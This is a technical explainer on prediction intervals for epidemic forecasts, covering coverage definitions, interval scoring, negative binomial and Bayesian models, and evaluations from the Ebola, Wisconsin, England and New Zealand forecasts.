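# Conformal and model-based prediction intervals for epidemic forecasts: how each reaches its target coverage

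## Epidemic counts, prediction intervals and three meanings of coverage

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability, called the nominal level and written 1−α. A 90% interval, for example, has α = 0.1. In epidemic forecasting, the observation is a count, usually of the cases, hospital admissions or deaths that a country or state will report in one of the next few weeks. Model-based and conformal methods both produce these intervals, and they differ mainly in where the stated probability comes from.

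The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes such ranges through the flu season. In mid-November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 new admissions for the week ending 28 November, three weeks past the last week of data. The upper end is about four times the lower, partly because a prediction interval has to allow for the scatter of single outcomes as well as uncertainty about their average. Someone who rolls a die enough times can estimate its mean of 3.5 as precisely as they like, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6. As data accumulate, a confidence interval for the mean keeps shrinking, while a prediction interval for the next outcome stops shrinking once it reaches the scatter of single outcomes.

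### What forecasters submit

Much of the evidence on epidemic intervals comes from forecast hubs, shared repositories to which many teams send forecasts of the same quantity in the same format. CDC started its influenza hub, FluSight, in 2013. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in April 2020 and took forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Two years later it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Both hubs now focus on weekly hospital admissions because, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*, admissions are widely reported and more numerous than deaths, and a hospital that expects a surge can add staff or postpone elective surgery.

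Teams forecast the four weeks after the latest published count, starting with the current week. Each week runs from Sunday to Saturday. FluSight covers 53 areas: the US as a whole, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico.

For each area and week, a team submits 23 quantiles of its predictive distribution, which is the probability distribution its model assigns to the future count. The 95% quantile is the number that the count should stay at or below with probability 95%. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* lists the FluSight levels as 1%, 2.5%, every fifth percent from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. Pairs of quantiles form central intervals. For example, the 5% and 95% quantiles bound the 90% interval, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles bound the 95% interval. The 23 quantiles give the median and eleven central intervals, with nominal levels from 10% to 98%.

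Forecasters in earlier flu challenges gave probabilities for fixed bins. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that COVID-19 counts varied too much across places and months for one set of bins to suit them all. Quantiles work at any scale, but Cramer and colleagues note that they omit the shape of the tails beyond the outermost quantiles and any correlation between outcomes. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether a bad first week would make a bad third week more likely. In the 2025–26 season, CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* began accepting sets of 100 simulated trajectories across weeks to capture this dependence.

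### Why the counts are hard to bracket

Epidemics grow and shrink by multiplication. If a state admits 1,000 patients this week, 10% weekly growth gives 1,331 admissions three weeks later, and 30% growth gives 2,197. A modest error in the growth rate therefore becomes a large error in the count, and near a peak it is unclear even whether the count will rise or fall. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) reports that forecast accuracy had declined during rapid changes that season.

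Counts also tend to be overdispersed, with a variance above their mean, because infections cluster. A Poisson distribution, the textbook choice for counts of independent events, cannot represent this because its variance equals its mean. With a mean of 60, its standard deviation is √60, or about 7.7, and its 95% quantile is about 73. A common alternative is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/ψ for mean μ and size parameter ψ. Bracher and colleagues use one with mean 60 and size 4 as an illustration, which has a variance of 60 + 3,600/4 = 960, a standard deviation of about 31 and a 95% quantile of 118. A hospital that planned for the 95% quantile would prepare 45 more beds under this distribution than under the Poisson, although both have a mean of 60 patients.

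Epidemic counts change after publication because some reports arrive late. The count for a given week usually rises as they come in, which epidemiologists call backfill. Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, give the example of a week that shows 90 cases after one week, 95 after five and 100 after ten. They saved successive versions of the dengue counts for 46 countries and territories in the Americas and found delays in 91.4% of the countries. Counts took 13.9 weeks on average to reach their final value. Some series take even longer. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, found that counts of COVID-19 insurance claims for 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to stabilize in most US states.

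Delay also uses up part of the forecast horizon. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), a report produced on 1 August 2025 used influenza data up to 19 July, so 13 days of its 28-day forecast had already passed. The newest figure is also incomplete when it arrives. For the latest week in its November 2026 forecast, CDC lists 30 states, and the country as a whole, as having fewer than 80% of hospitals reporting.

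An interval can miss because the forecaster started from 90 cases when the true figure was 100, even if the forecaster judged the growth rate correctly. Forecasts for CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* are due on Wednesday night, when only a preliminary release of the week's data is out; the official release follows on Friday. FluSight encourages its teams to allow for uncertainty in the reported values. Testing a method on finalised old data gives a "best case" result that nobody could have had in real time, according to *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*. To avoid this, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* weights models by past performance scored only on data available at the time of forecasting.

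### Marginal, conditional and long-run coverage

Once the outcomes are in, anyone can compute the empirical coverage of a set of intervals, the share of outcomes that fell inside:

$$\text{empirical coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_t \le y_t \le u_t\}$$

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, y is the outcome, and the indicator **1** equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Intervals at the 90% level may be unsound even if their empirical coverage is near 90%.

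Suppose a model issues 50 weekly forecasts, each with a 90% prediction interval. The interval contains the outcome in all 40 quiet weeks but in only five of the ten weeks of rapid growth. Overall coverage is 45 out of 50, exactly 90%, but it is only 50% in the growth weeks, when a hospital manager most needs the forecast. Whether the intervals have "90% coverage" therefore depends on which of three properties one means.

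Marginal coverage is the probability of containing the outcome, averaged over everything random:

$$\Pr\{Y \in C\} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where C is the interval. If four weeks in five are quiet, the interval in the example has it, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Standard conformal methods guarantee marginal coverage when the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The average extends over the past data from which the forecaster built the interval, and this weakens the guarantee more than one might expect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that an unusual batch of past data can lead to misses on nearly all future outcomes without violating it. The guarantee belongs to the procedure over many imagined repetitions, while a health department lives through one. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026)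 separates the two questions with an example from electricity demand, in which intervals with a nominal level of 90% contain 85% of outcomes in the next evaluation window.

Conditional coverage is the probability of containing the outcome in a given situation x:

$$\Pr\{Y \in C \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

In the example, coverage is 100% in quiet weeks and 50% in growth weeks, so the interval lacks conditional coverage. Most forecast users probably have this property in mind, but it can't be guaranteed in practice without assumptions. According to *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), a method that guaranteed it for any distribution would need intervals of infinite expected length whenever the situation x varies continuously.

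A weaker version is possible for groups of situations that are not too rare. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes the crude way to achieve it, which is to raise the marginal level. In the example, growth weeks make up a fifth of all weeks. If an interval misses 2% of the time overall, it can miss at most 10% of the time in growth weeks, which happens when every miss falls there. A 98% marginal guarantee therefore secures 90% coverage in growth weeks, but it also requires wider intervals in quiet weeks. For rarer situations, the required marginal level approaches 100%.

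Long-run coverage is the share of outcomes contained over a long sequence of forecasts. It holds exactly when the share of misses settles at α:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{y_t \notin C_t\} = \alpha$$

This formula contains no probabilities. It describes only the sequence of outcomes that actually happens, and a method can achieve this coverage without any model of the epidemic. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proved that a method that adjusts to its own misses achieves long-run coverage, whatever process generates the data. The weakness is that a long-run average can hide long periods of failure. Intervals that contained every outcome for nine seasons and none in the tenth would have 90% coverage over the decade. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for conformal intervals, notes that neither marginal nor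 long-run validity implies coverage at each forecast date, in each stretch of weeks, or for the whole path of the next several weeks at once.

### Why width has to count

An interval from zero to infinity contains every possible count, so it has perfect marginal, conditional and long-run coverage, but it is useless as a forecast. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* describes a method that outputs the whole number line with probability 1−α and an empty set otherwise. This method has exactly the right conditional coverage in every situation, but its output contains no information about the data. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) therefore compares the expected lengths of prediction sets that reach the required coverage.

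Forecasters call narrowness sharpness, and the interval score combines it with coverage. For a central 1−α interval from l to u and an outcome y,

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}$$

The interval score is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a penalty proportional to the distance from the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times that distance. Suppose a 90% interval runs from 30 to 110 admissions. If 65 patients are admitted, the score is the width, 80. If 120 are admitted, the outcome is 10 above the upper endpoint, and the score is 80 + 20 × 10 = 280.

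Raising u by one admission always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above u. On average, these effects balance when the outcome lies above u with probability α/2, which defines the upper end of a central interval. The factor 2/α therefore gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their actual quantiles. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

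The weighted interval score (WIS) extends the idea to all K intervals and the median m:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a forecast has a median of 60 admissions, a 50% interval from 45 to 80 and a 90% interval from 30 to 110, and 120 patients are admitted. The median term is ½ × 60 = 30. The 50% interval scores 35 + 4 × 40 = 195, which contributes 48.75 after multiplying by its weight of 0.25. The 90% interval scores 80 + 20 × 10 = 280, which contributes 14 after multiplying by its weight of 0.05. The sum is 92.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 37.1 admissions. The WIS has the same unit as the data, so it can be read much like an absolute error. Here it is lower than the median's error of 60 because the intervals extend towards the observed count. Had 65 patients been admitted, the WIS would have been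 6.1, slightly worse than the median's error of 5, because the score also increases with interval width.

Coverage and WIS can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two flu models, KCDE and SARIMA, over the 2016–17 season. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes one week ahead and KCDE's contained all of them, so SARIMA came closer to the nominal level. KCDE still had the better average WIS, 0.25 against 0.35 percentage points. The intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA incurred penalties for the outcomes that fell outside its intervals.

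A good WIS also does not show that intervals cover. In another of their examples, 190 patients arrive, far above the 95% quantiles of two competing forecasts. The sharper forecast gets the better WIS because its quantiles lie somewhat closer to 190.

Average coverage and average WIS also weight forecasts differently. Each forecast counts equally towards coverage, so the many quiet weeks dominate. Large states and busy weeks dominate average WIS because errors there involve more patients. Anyone judging intervals for use in a surge needs both figures, and preferably separate coverage for the growth weeks.

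### How precisely a record measures coverage

Empirical coverage is an estimate, and short epidemic records make it imprecise. If n forecasts miss independently of one another and the true coverage is p, the standard error of the empirical coverage is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 50, this is about 4 percentage points, so an observed coverage anywhere from roughly 82% to 98% is compatible with a true coverage of 90%. An observed coverage of 85% would be weak evidence of a fault with 50 forecasts but strong evidence with 500 independent forecasts.

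Epidemic forecasts seldom miss independently. When cases exceed the forecast one week, they tend to exceed it the next week and in neighbouring states as well. Suppose the 50 forecasts fall into ten groups of five, and misses within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimated coverage rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and its standard error rises from 4 to more than 7 percentage points. The 50 forecasts therefore carry as much information as about 17 independent ones. A study that reports coverage over thousands of combinations of state, week and horizon may rest on only a few separate waves.

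Conditional coverage is even harder to measure because each situation occurs in only part of the record. With ten growth weeks, the standard error of estimated coverage is 9.5 percentage points when true coverage is 90%, even if misses are independent. Under independence, intervals with true 90% coverage would miss five or more of the ten weeks in only about one in 600 such records, so five misses would be a clear warning. But growth weeks come in runs, and five misses would be much weaker evidence if all ten weeks belonged to a single wave.

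A forecaster can aim for a nominal coverage level by assuming a probability model for the counts and taking the interval from its predictive distribution. Alternatively, they can record past forecast errors and make the interval wide enough to have contained the required share of them.

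## Intervals from parametric and Bayesian models

To build a model-based interval, the forecaster chooses a probability model for future counts, estimates its parameters from past counts, simulates the epidemic forward and takes the interval from the simulated outcomes. A 90% interval contains 90% of the simulated outcomes, but how often it contains the real outcome depends on how closely the model resembles the epidemic.

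### From a model to an interval

The forecaster first needs a rule for the expected count given the past. An autoregressive model computes the expected count from recent counts, for example by making its logarithm a linear function of the time of year and the logarithm of last week's count. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) replaces the linear function with a neural network that takes in the recent counts of a place, its five nearest neighbours and the whole country.

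Endemic-epidemic models, which Huang describes as the standard tool of surveillance epidemiology, add up three sources of cases:

$$\mu_{s,t} = \nu_{s,t} + \lambda\,Y_{s,t-1} + \phi\sum_{s'} w_{s',s}\,Y_{s',t-1}$$

Here μ is the expected count in place s and week t, ν is a background rate that may vary with the season, λ scales the place's own count from last week, and φ scales a weighted sum of last week's counts in neighbouring places.

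Renewal models work with infections. The expected number of new infections is

$$R_t\sum_{s\ge 1} g_s\,I_{t-s}$$

where I is the number of infections on a past day, the weight g is the probability that one infection leads to the next after s days, and R is the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. If R is 1.2 and the weighted sum of recent infections is 100, the model expects 120 new ones. A compartmental model also keeps track of who can still catch the disease. It divides a population of N people into groups such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered (SEIR), and it sets the expected number of new infections to βSI/N, where β is the transmission rate. As the susceptible group S shrinks, the epidemic slows by itself.

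The forecaster then chooses a distribution for the count around its mean. The usual choice is the negative binomial, with its size parameter now written k:

$$\Pr(Y=y)=\frac{\Gamma(y+k)}{\Gamma(k)\,y!}\left(\frac{k}{k+\mu}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{\mu}{k+\mu}\right)^{y},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{k}$$

This formula results if the admission rate varies from week to week according to a gamma distribution with mean μ and variance μ²/k, and patients arrive as a Poisson process at each week's rate. The Poisson arrivals contribute μ to the variance and the varying rate contributes μ²/k. For large counts, the varying rate dominates and the standard deviation is close to μ/√k, which is 32% of the mean for k = 10 and 20% for k = 25. As k grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson.

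Maximum likelihood estimates a single best value for each parameter, while Bayesian methods give many parameter sets, drawn in proportion to their posterior probability. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* uses a renewal model with a particle filter for the winter of 2025. The filter runs 100,000 simulated epidemics forward one day at a time. After each day it resamples them, favouring those that match the reported count. The forecast starts from the simulations that remain at the last data point.

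An autoregressive model with fixed parameters gives the predictive distribution for one week ahead directly from its formula. For later weeks, the forecaster has to simulate. The program draws a count for week one, uses it to compute the mean for week two, draws again, and continues to the last horizon. After 1,000 such paths, it sorts the simulated counts for each week. The 50th and 950th smallest counts are roughly the 5% and 95% quantiles. Simulation adds little error, because the actual level of a 95% quantile found this way has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points.

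### A forecast of 200 admissions

If the model's mean forecast for next week is 200 admissions and k is 10, the variance is 200 + 200²/10 = 4,200, so the standard deviation is about 65. A Poisson model with the same mean has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

The 90% interval runs from 106 to 317, the 5% and 95% quantiles of this negative binomial. It extends 94 below the mean and 117 above it because the distribution has a longer right tail.

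A forecaster who used the Poisson model would issue a 95% interval of 173 to 228. If the counts follow the negative binomial, 37% of them fall below 173 and 30% fall above 228, so the interval contains only 33% of outcomes. The forecaster has the mean right, so the entire shortfall comes from underestimating the variance.

In an autoregressive model, scatter also accumulates over the horizon, because each week's simulated count determines the expected count for the next. If there is no growth, so that each week's expected count equals the previous week's count, then with k = 10 and a starting value of 200 the standard deviation is 65 one week ahead, 94 two weeks ahead and 118 three weeks ahead. In the New Zealand model, the negative binomial scatter affects only the reporting of cases, while the underlying infections follow a Poisson renewal process. An unusually high or low daily count therefore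 does not affect later days, and most of the widening comes from uncertainty about the reproduction number.

### Why low counts produce overcoverage

Counts are whole numbers, so an interval cannot always have exactly its nominal probability. For a Poisson mean of 1, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%. The 5% quantile is 0, because 0 alone has a probability above 5%. The 95% quantile is 3, because the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 add up to only 92.0%. The central 90% interval is therefore 0 to 3, and it contains 98.1% of outcomes even though the model is correct.

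The excess coverage is larger for narrower intervals. The central 50% interval for the same distribution runs from 0 to 2 and contains 92% of the probability. At a mean of 200 the excess almost disappears, and the central 90% interval, from 106 to 317, contains 90.2%.

In small places or quiet months, near-perfect coverage may come from rounding alone. It can offset undercoverage elsewhere when an evaluator pools all places and weeks.

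### Plug-in and posterior predictive intervals

The example assumed that the mean and k were known. In practice, the forecaster estimates them, and a plug-in interval treats the estimates as the true values. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, point out that ignoring the sampling error in the estimates usually makes the interval's coverage differ from the nominal level.

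A Bayesian forecaster averages over the parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data x:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. The factor p(y | θ) is the distribution of the future count given parameters θ, and p(θ | x) is the posterior distribution of those parameters. To sample from the predictive distribution, one draws a parameter set from the posterior, simulates one path with those parameters, and repeats.

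Suppose a hospital admits patients at a constant rate, and 50 arrive in five weeks. The plug-in distribution for the sixth week is Poisson with mean 10 and variance 10. With a standard vague prior, the posterior for the rate has mean 10 and variance 2, and the posterior predictive distribution is a negative binomial with mean 10 and variance 12. After 50 weeks at the same rate, the negative binomial's variance would be 10.2, and the two distributions would be nearly the same.

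Epidemic forecasts are more sensitive to estimation error because errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose a state has 110 admissions this week, and the estimated growth rate is 0.2 per week on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.1. Three weeks ahead, the expected count is 110 × e^0.6, or about 200. The 95% range for that expected count is 111 to 361, not including the random variation of individual counts around it. A plug-in interval treats the expected count as exactly 200 and ignores the uncertainty in the growth rate.

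Non-Bayesian forecasters can also allow for estimation error. In the calibration bootstrap that Tian and colleagues describe, the forecaster simulates many data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and records where a new simulated outcome falls in the refitted distribution. If only 93% of outcomes fall below their refitted 95% quantiles, the forecaster uses a higher quantile for the real forecast.

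### What each interval guarantees

Tian and colleagues call a method exact if its coverage equals 1−α for every possible value of the parameters, and conservative if its coverage is at least 1−α for every value. They call it asymptotically correct if coverage approaches 1−α as the amount of data n grows:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta\{Y\in C(X_n)\}\to 1-\alpha \quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

If the assumed model contains the true distribution and regularity conditions hold, the coverage of plug-in intervals approaches the target as the sample size n grows. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) states that, for a continuous outcome, the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The calibration bootstrap reduces this to 1/n². With counts, rounding adds a further discrepancy, which does not vanish with more data if the mean stays low. In some problems, the coverage of plug-in intervals does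 not approach the target however much data is available, although the calibration bootstrap can still work.

These textbook results mostly concern independent observations, but an epidemic produces a single series of dependent ones. For that case, Huang proves that the coverage error h weeks ahead grows at most with the square root of h and shrinks as the fitted mean and size approach the true ones. Simulation with B paths adds an error of order 1/√B. The theorem requires the assumed model to be correct, and it does not guarantee that the training procedure fits the network well in practice.

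The Bayesian guarantee is of another kind, and it holds for any amount of data. Let π be the prior distribution of the parameters and m the distribution of data sets that the prior and the model imply together. Then, for a continuous outcome,

$$\int \Pr\nolimits_\theta\{Y\in C(X)\}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta=\int \Pr\{Y\in C(x)\mid X=x\}\,m(x)\,dx=1-\alpha$$

The left side averages the coverage at each parameter value over the prior. The middle expression computes the same overall probability by averaging over data sets. The forecaster constructs the interval to contain exactly 1−α of the posterior predictive probability for every data set x, so the average is also 1−α. For counts, the interval contains at least 1−α for every data set, so the average is also at least 1−α.

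Coverage averaged over the prior can hide large differences between seasons, just as an average over all weeks can hide differences between quiet and growth weeks. If the prior gives severe seasons a probability of 20%, intervals that cover 95% of outcomes in ordinary seasons and only 70% in severe ones still average 90%. If severe seasons are more common than the prior assumes, average coverage falls below 90%. Tian and colleagues show that, for some simple families of continuous distributions, a particular prior makes coverage exact for every parameter value, but epidemic models are very different from those families.

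If the prior and the model are right, the interval also contains the outcome with its nominal probability given the actual past data, including data that show a surge. By assuming the model, the forecaster gets a form of conditional coverage that distribution-free methods cannot offer.

### When the model is wrong

Both guarantees rely on probabilities computed under the assumed model. If the counts come from some other process, the fitted distribution in the asymptotic argument converges to the wrong distribution, and the Bayesian guarantee averages coverage over data sets that the epidemic would not produce. Averaging over parameters does not solve this, because the posterior assigns probability only to versions of the assumed model.

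More data may not correct the coverage of a misspecified model, because the estimates typically converge to the member of the assumed family closest to the truth. If a Poisson model is fitted to the negative binomial counts in the example, its estimated mean converges to 200 and its 95% interval converges to 173–228. Coverage remains at a third even as uncertainty about the mean disappears.

More data can even make a model's range miss a value it would otherwise have included. In the example of the state with 110 admissions and a growth rate of 0.2, suppose the model assumes constant growth. A longer record reduces the standard error from 0.1 to 0.02, which narrows the 95% range for the expected count in three weeks from 111–361 to 178–225. If people become more cautious and growth drops to 0.05, the expected count is 128, which is inside the wider range but outside the narrower one. The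 standard error measures how well past data determine a constant growth rate and doesn't allow for a change in that rate. A prediction interval from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 200 and k = 10 would still include 128, so wide scatter in the counts can partly compensate for errors in the mean.

A model can also be adequate for each place but wrong for their total. Huang forecast weekly notifications of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures, assuming that the prefectures' counts are independent given the past. The 95% intervals for national totals contained the actual total in only 81% to 92% of weeks. Even a small dependence can produce such a shortfall. If all prefectures had equal variances and every pair had a correlation of 0.02, the variance of the total would be 1 + 46 × 0.02 = 1.92 times its value under independence. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the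 total about 84% of the time.

Intervals from a negative binomial model can still be too narrow. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) describes a model of computer disk failures whose extra variance represents only uncertainty about each drive type's failure rate. That variance shrinks as failures accumulate, so the distribution approaches the Poisson. Where the predicted count was at least five failures in a year, the model's 95% intervals contained 47% of the observed counts. For new drive types, about which less was known, they contained 94%. Variants with added random shocks reached 94% to 97%. In an epidemic forecast, k likewise has to represent variation that would remain even if every parameter were known exactly.

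### The modeller's remedies

Most current epidemic models let transmission change over time. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) let the logarithm of the transmission rate follow a random walk and estimated its typical step size from the data. Such a model can fit almost any past curve. To forecast, the modeller must decide whether the walk continues or stops at its last value.

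Holding transmission fixed over the forecast period narrows the intervals and assumes that current conditions will last. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports a 14-day forecast from 17 July 2022 that did this while transmission was still declining from a June peak. Depending on the age group, the 95% intervals contained between 11 and 13 of the 14 daily outcomes, and the forecasts ran slightly high. That error is consistent with holding transmission fixed during a decline, but one forecast date is little evidence.

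Letting the random walk in the log transmission rate continue through the forecast period widens the interval without moving its centre, because a random walk has no preferred direction. It also skews the forecast upwards. If the log transmission rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 at some horizon, the 95% quantile of the rate is 2.3 times its median and the 5% quantile is 0.44 times its median. The higher rates compound over several rounds of infection and produce very large epidemics. The New Zealand forecasters instead used a Gaussian process, a random curve that drifts back towards a reproduction number of 1 over a time scale of about 30 days.

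Modellers can also add noise directly. Compartmental models need it because chance alone causes little relative variation in a large epidemic. If millions of people each have a small, independent chance of infection and the model expects 10,000 infections, the standard deviation is about 100, or 1%. Aalto, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring*, found that assuming a uniform, well-mixed population severely underestimates the noise in European influenza-like illness. They multiply the variance by a fitted factor and add a term that does not depend on the size of the epidemic. Without that term, the model's uncertainty shrinks around an estimate of almost no cases during the summer, when many countries stop reporting, and the model responds poorly when reports resume. They then set the overall noise level by comparing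 past forecasts with outcomes, which is a step towards using past errors to correct the intervals.

Coverage also depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution. In *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* (2026), Xiong, Peng and colleagues combined ten models to forecast daily cases in Hong Kong and assumed normally distributed errors. They chose how many past errors to use so that the 95% intervals covered at least 95% of the training data. In the test period, July to December 2022, the 90% intervals covered 79.0% of case counts, and coverage fell as the forecast horizon lengthened. A distribution with heavier tails might have raised coverage, but coverage may also have been low because errors grew between the training and test periods.

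Wider priors help mainly at the start of an outbreak. A wide prior on the growth rate widens the first few forecast intervals but has little effect once more data arrive. Wide priors help for longer on quantities that the data barely constrain, such as how quickly transmission can change, because a single wave contains few turning points.

Predictive checks can show that a model needs a remedy. The modeller simulates data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look like a typical simulation. For forecasts, a standard check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the predicted probability of a count no larger than the one observed. If the forecasts are right, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clustering at both ends means the intervals are too narrow, and clustering in the middle means they are too wide. Discrete counts distort this pattern. A randomised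 version removes the distortion by drawing a value at random between the predicted probability of a count smaller than the one observed and the original PIT value.

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model is well specified. Funk and colleagues warn that a flexible transmission rate lets a model fit many different curves and might hide misspecification. Useful checks compare the model's forecasts with outcomes that were not used to fit it.

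### Ebola in Sierra Leone, 2014–15

Funk and colleagues checked their own forecasts this way. Each week during the West African Ebola epidemic, they fitted an SEIR model with random-walk transmission and negative binomial reporting, and they published forecasts online. They later evaluated the forecasts for Western Area, Sierra Leone, where the epidemic lasted 27 weeks. That gave them 24 forecasts one week ahead and 21 four weeks ahead.

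The researchers tested whether the randomised PIT values were spread evenly. This test checks all quantile levels together, so it doesn't give the coverage of any single interval. They took a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration and 0.01 or less as good evidence of miscalibration. The best of 16 ways of projecting the fitted model forward had p-values of 0.26 at one week ahead, 0.14 at two weeks, 0.03 at three and below 0.01 at four. They concluded that calibration was good for up to two or three weeks and then deteriorated rapidly. With about two dozen forecasts, however, the test could easily miss moderate miscalibration at the short horizons.

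The version that the team had published did worse, with a p-value of 0.02 even one week ahead. It included chance variation in transmission and reporting, while the best version left this noise out of the projection. The published intervals were therefore probably in the wrong place as well as too narrow. The estimated reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August to 0.3 in early February, but a model without a trend projected that transmission would stay at its current level. The best version overestimated cases by more at longer horizons.

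Simpler models were competitive. A plain autoregressive model was less well calibrated than the best version, but it had narrower forecasts and a better overall score from two weeks ahead onwards. The paper recommends checking calibration first and comparing scores only among models that pass. It also notes that tracking calibration during the epidemic would have shown that the published version was a poor choice, because the ranking of versions changed little from early on.

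### Wisconsin, autumn 2020

*Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations in Wisconsin* (Aravamuthan, Mandujano Reyes and colleagues, 2023) forecasts cases and hospital admissions for the state's seven emergency-readiness regions during the surge from 20 September to 6 December 2020. The case forecasts use EpiNow2, a widely used software package for Bayesian renewal models, with negative binomial reporting. The model was refitted every week to the last 28 days of data and held the reproduction number constant over the forecast. The admissions forecasts use a Bayesian regression with a log-normal distribution, a smooth trend and day-of-the-week effects.

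| Horizon | Cases in 50% interval | Cases in 90% interval | Admissions in 50% interval | Admissions in 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 68.3% | 96.8% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| 3 days | 67.7% | 97.9% | 70.2% | 84.5% |
| 7 days | 70.7% | 98.6% | 68.9% | 84.7% |

Aravamuthan and colleagues compared the case forecasts with the median estimate from the same model, refitted with 14 more days of data, rather than with reported cases. That median is smoother than daily reports and shares the model's assumptions, so the intervals cover it more easily. Coverage of 97% to 99% makes the case intervals appear too wide, but it measures only how well the forecasts agreed with the model's own later estimates. Coverage of the reported counts could have been considerably lower.

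The admissions forecasts are the better test because they were compared with observed values. Their 50% intervals contained too many outcomes, while their 90% intervals contained too few at three and seven days. Widening or narrowing all the intervals together cannot correct both errors. This suggests that the forecast distribution had too little probability in its tails, with most days closer to the forecast than expected and a few much further away. Low counts may also have contributed, since one region accounted for the vast majority of admissions. The longest horizon, seven days, is much shorter than the four weeks that forecast hubs ask for.

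### Age groups in England, 2020–21

In *Evaluating the use of social contact data to produce age-specific short-term forecasts*, Munday, Abbott and colleagues (2023) extended the renewal model to several age groups that infect one another. On 29 dates between October 2020 and November 2021, they forecast both reported cases and infections estimated from a national survey, one to four weeks ahead. They used four versions of the model, which represented contact between age groups differently. The most detailed version used a weekly survey of people's social contacts.

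None of the versions was well calibrated overall. The contact-survey version did best when forecasting infections one week ahead, but fewer than 75% of outcomes fell inside its 90% intervals. Coverage typically worsened at longer horizons. Munday and colleagues used the final data, cut off at each forecast date, so late reports cannot have caused the shortfall. Real-time forecasts from the same models would probably have done worse.

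Coverage also depended heavily on the period. Over Christmas and the third lockdown, when behaviour was steady, the contact-survey version's 90% intervals for infections contained more than 80% of outcomes at every horizon. During the second lockdown, the 90% intervals from two of the other versions contained no outcomes. That lockdown lasted only four weeks and the team forecast fortnightly, so this result comes from very few forecast dates, though 0% is far below the 90% target.

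The model's assumptions probably explain this. Within each eight-week fit, transmission could change only through measured contacts and immunity, and the projections used contacts from the week of the forecast. For reported cases, the prior centred the unexplained scatter at 5% of the expected count, compared with 32% for a negative binomial with k = 10. National weekly counts are smoother than a single state's, so small scatter is a reasonable description of reporting, but it adds little width to the intervals to cover errors in the predicted course of the epidemic.

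### New Zealand, winter 2025

The New Zealand forecasts erred in the opposite direction. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* evaluates 20 weekly rounds of 28-day forecasts, from 4 May to 14 September 2025, against the data available after the season. The 95% intervals contained 99.5% of daily COVID-19 cases, 97.7% of COVID-19 admissions, 99.6% of influenza admissions and 98.2% of admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The 50% intervals contained between 60.9% and 68.5% of observations. The paper calls the model overly conservative.

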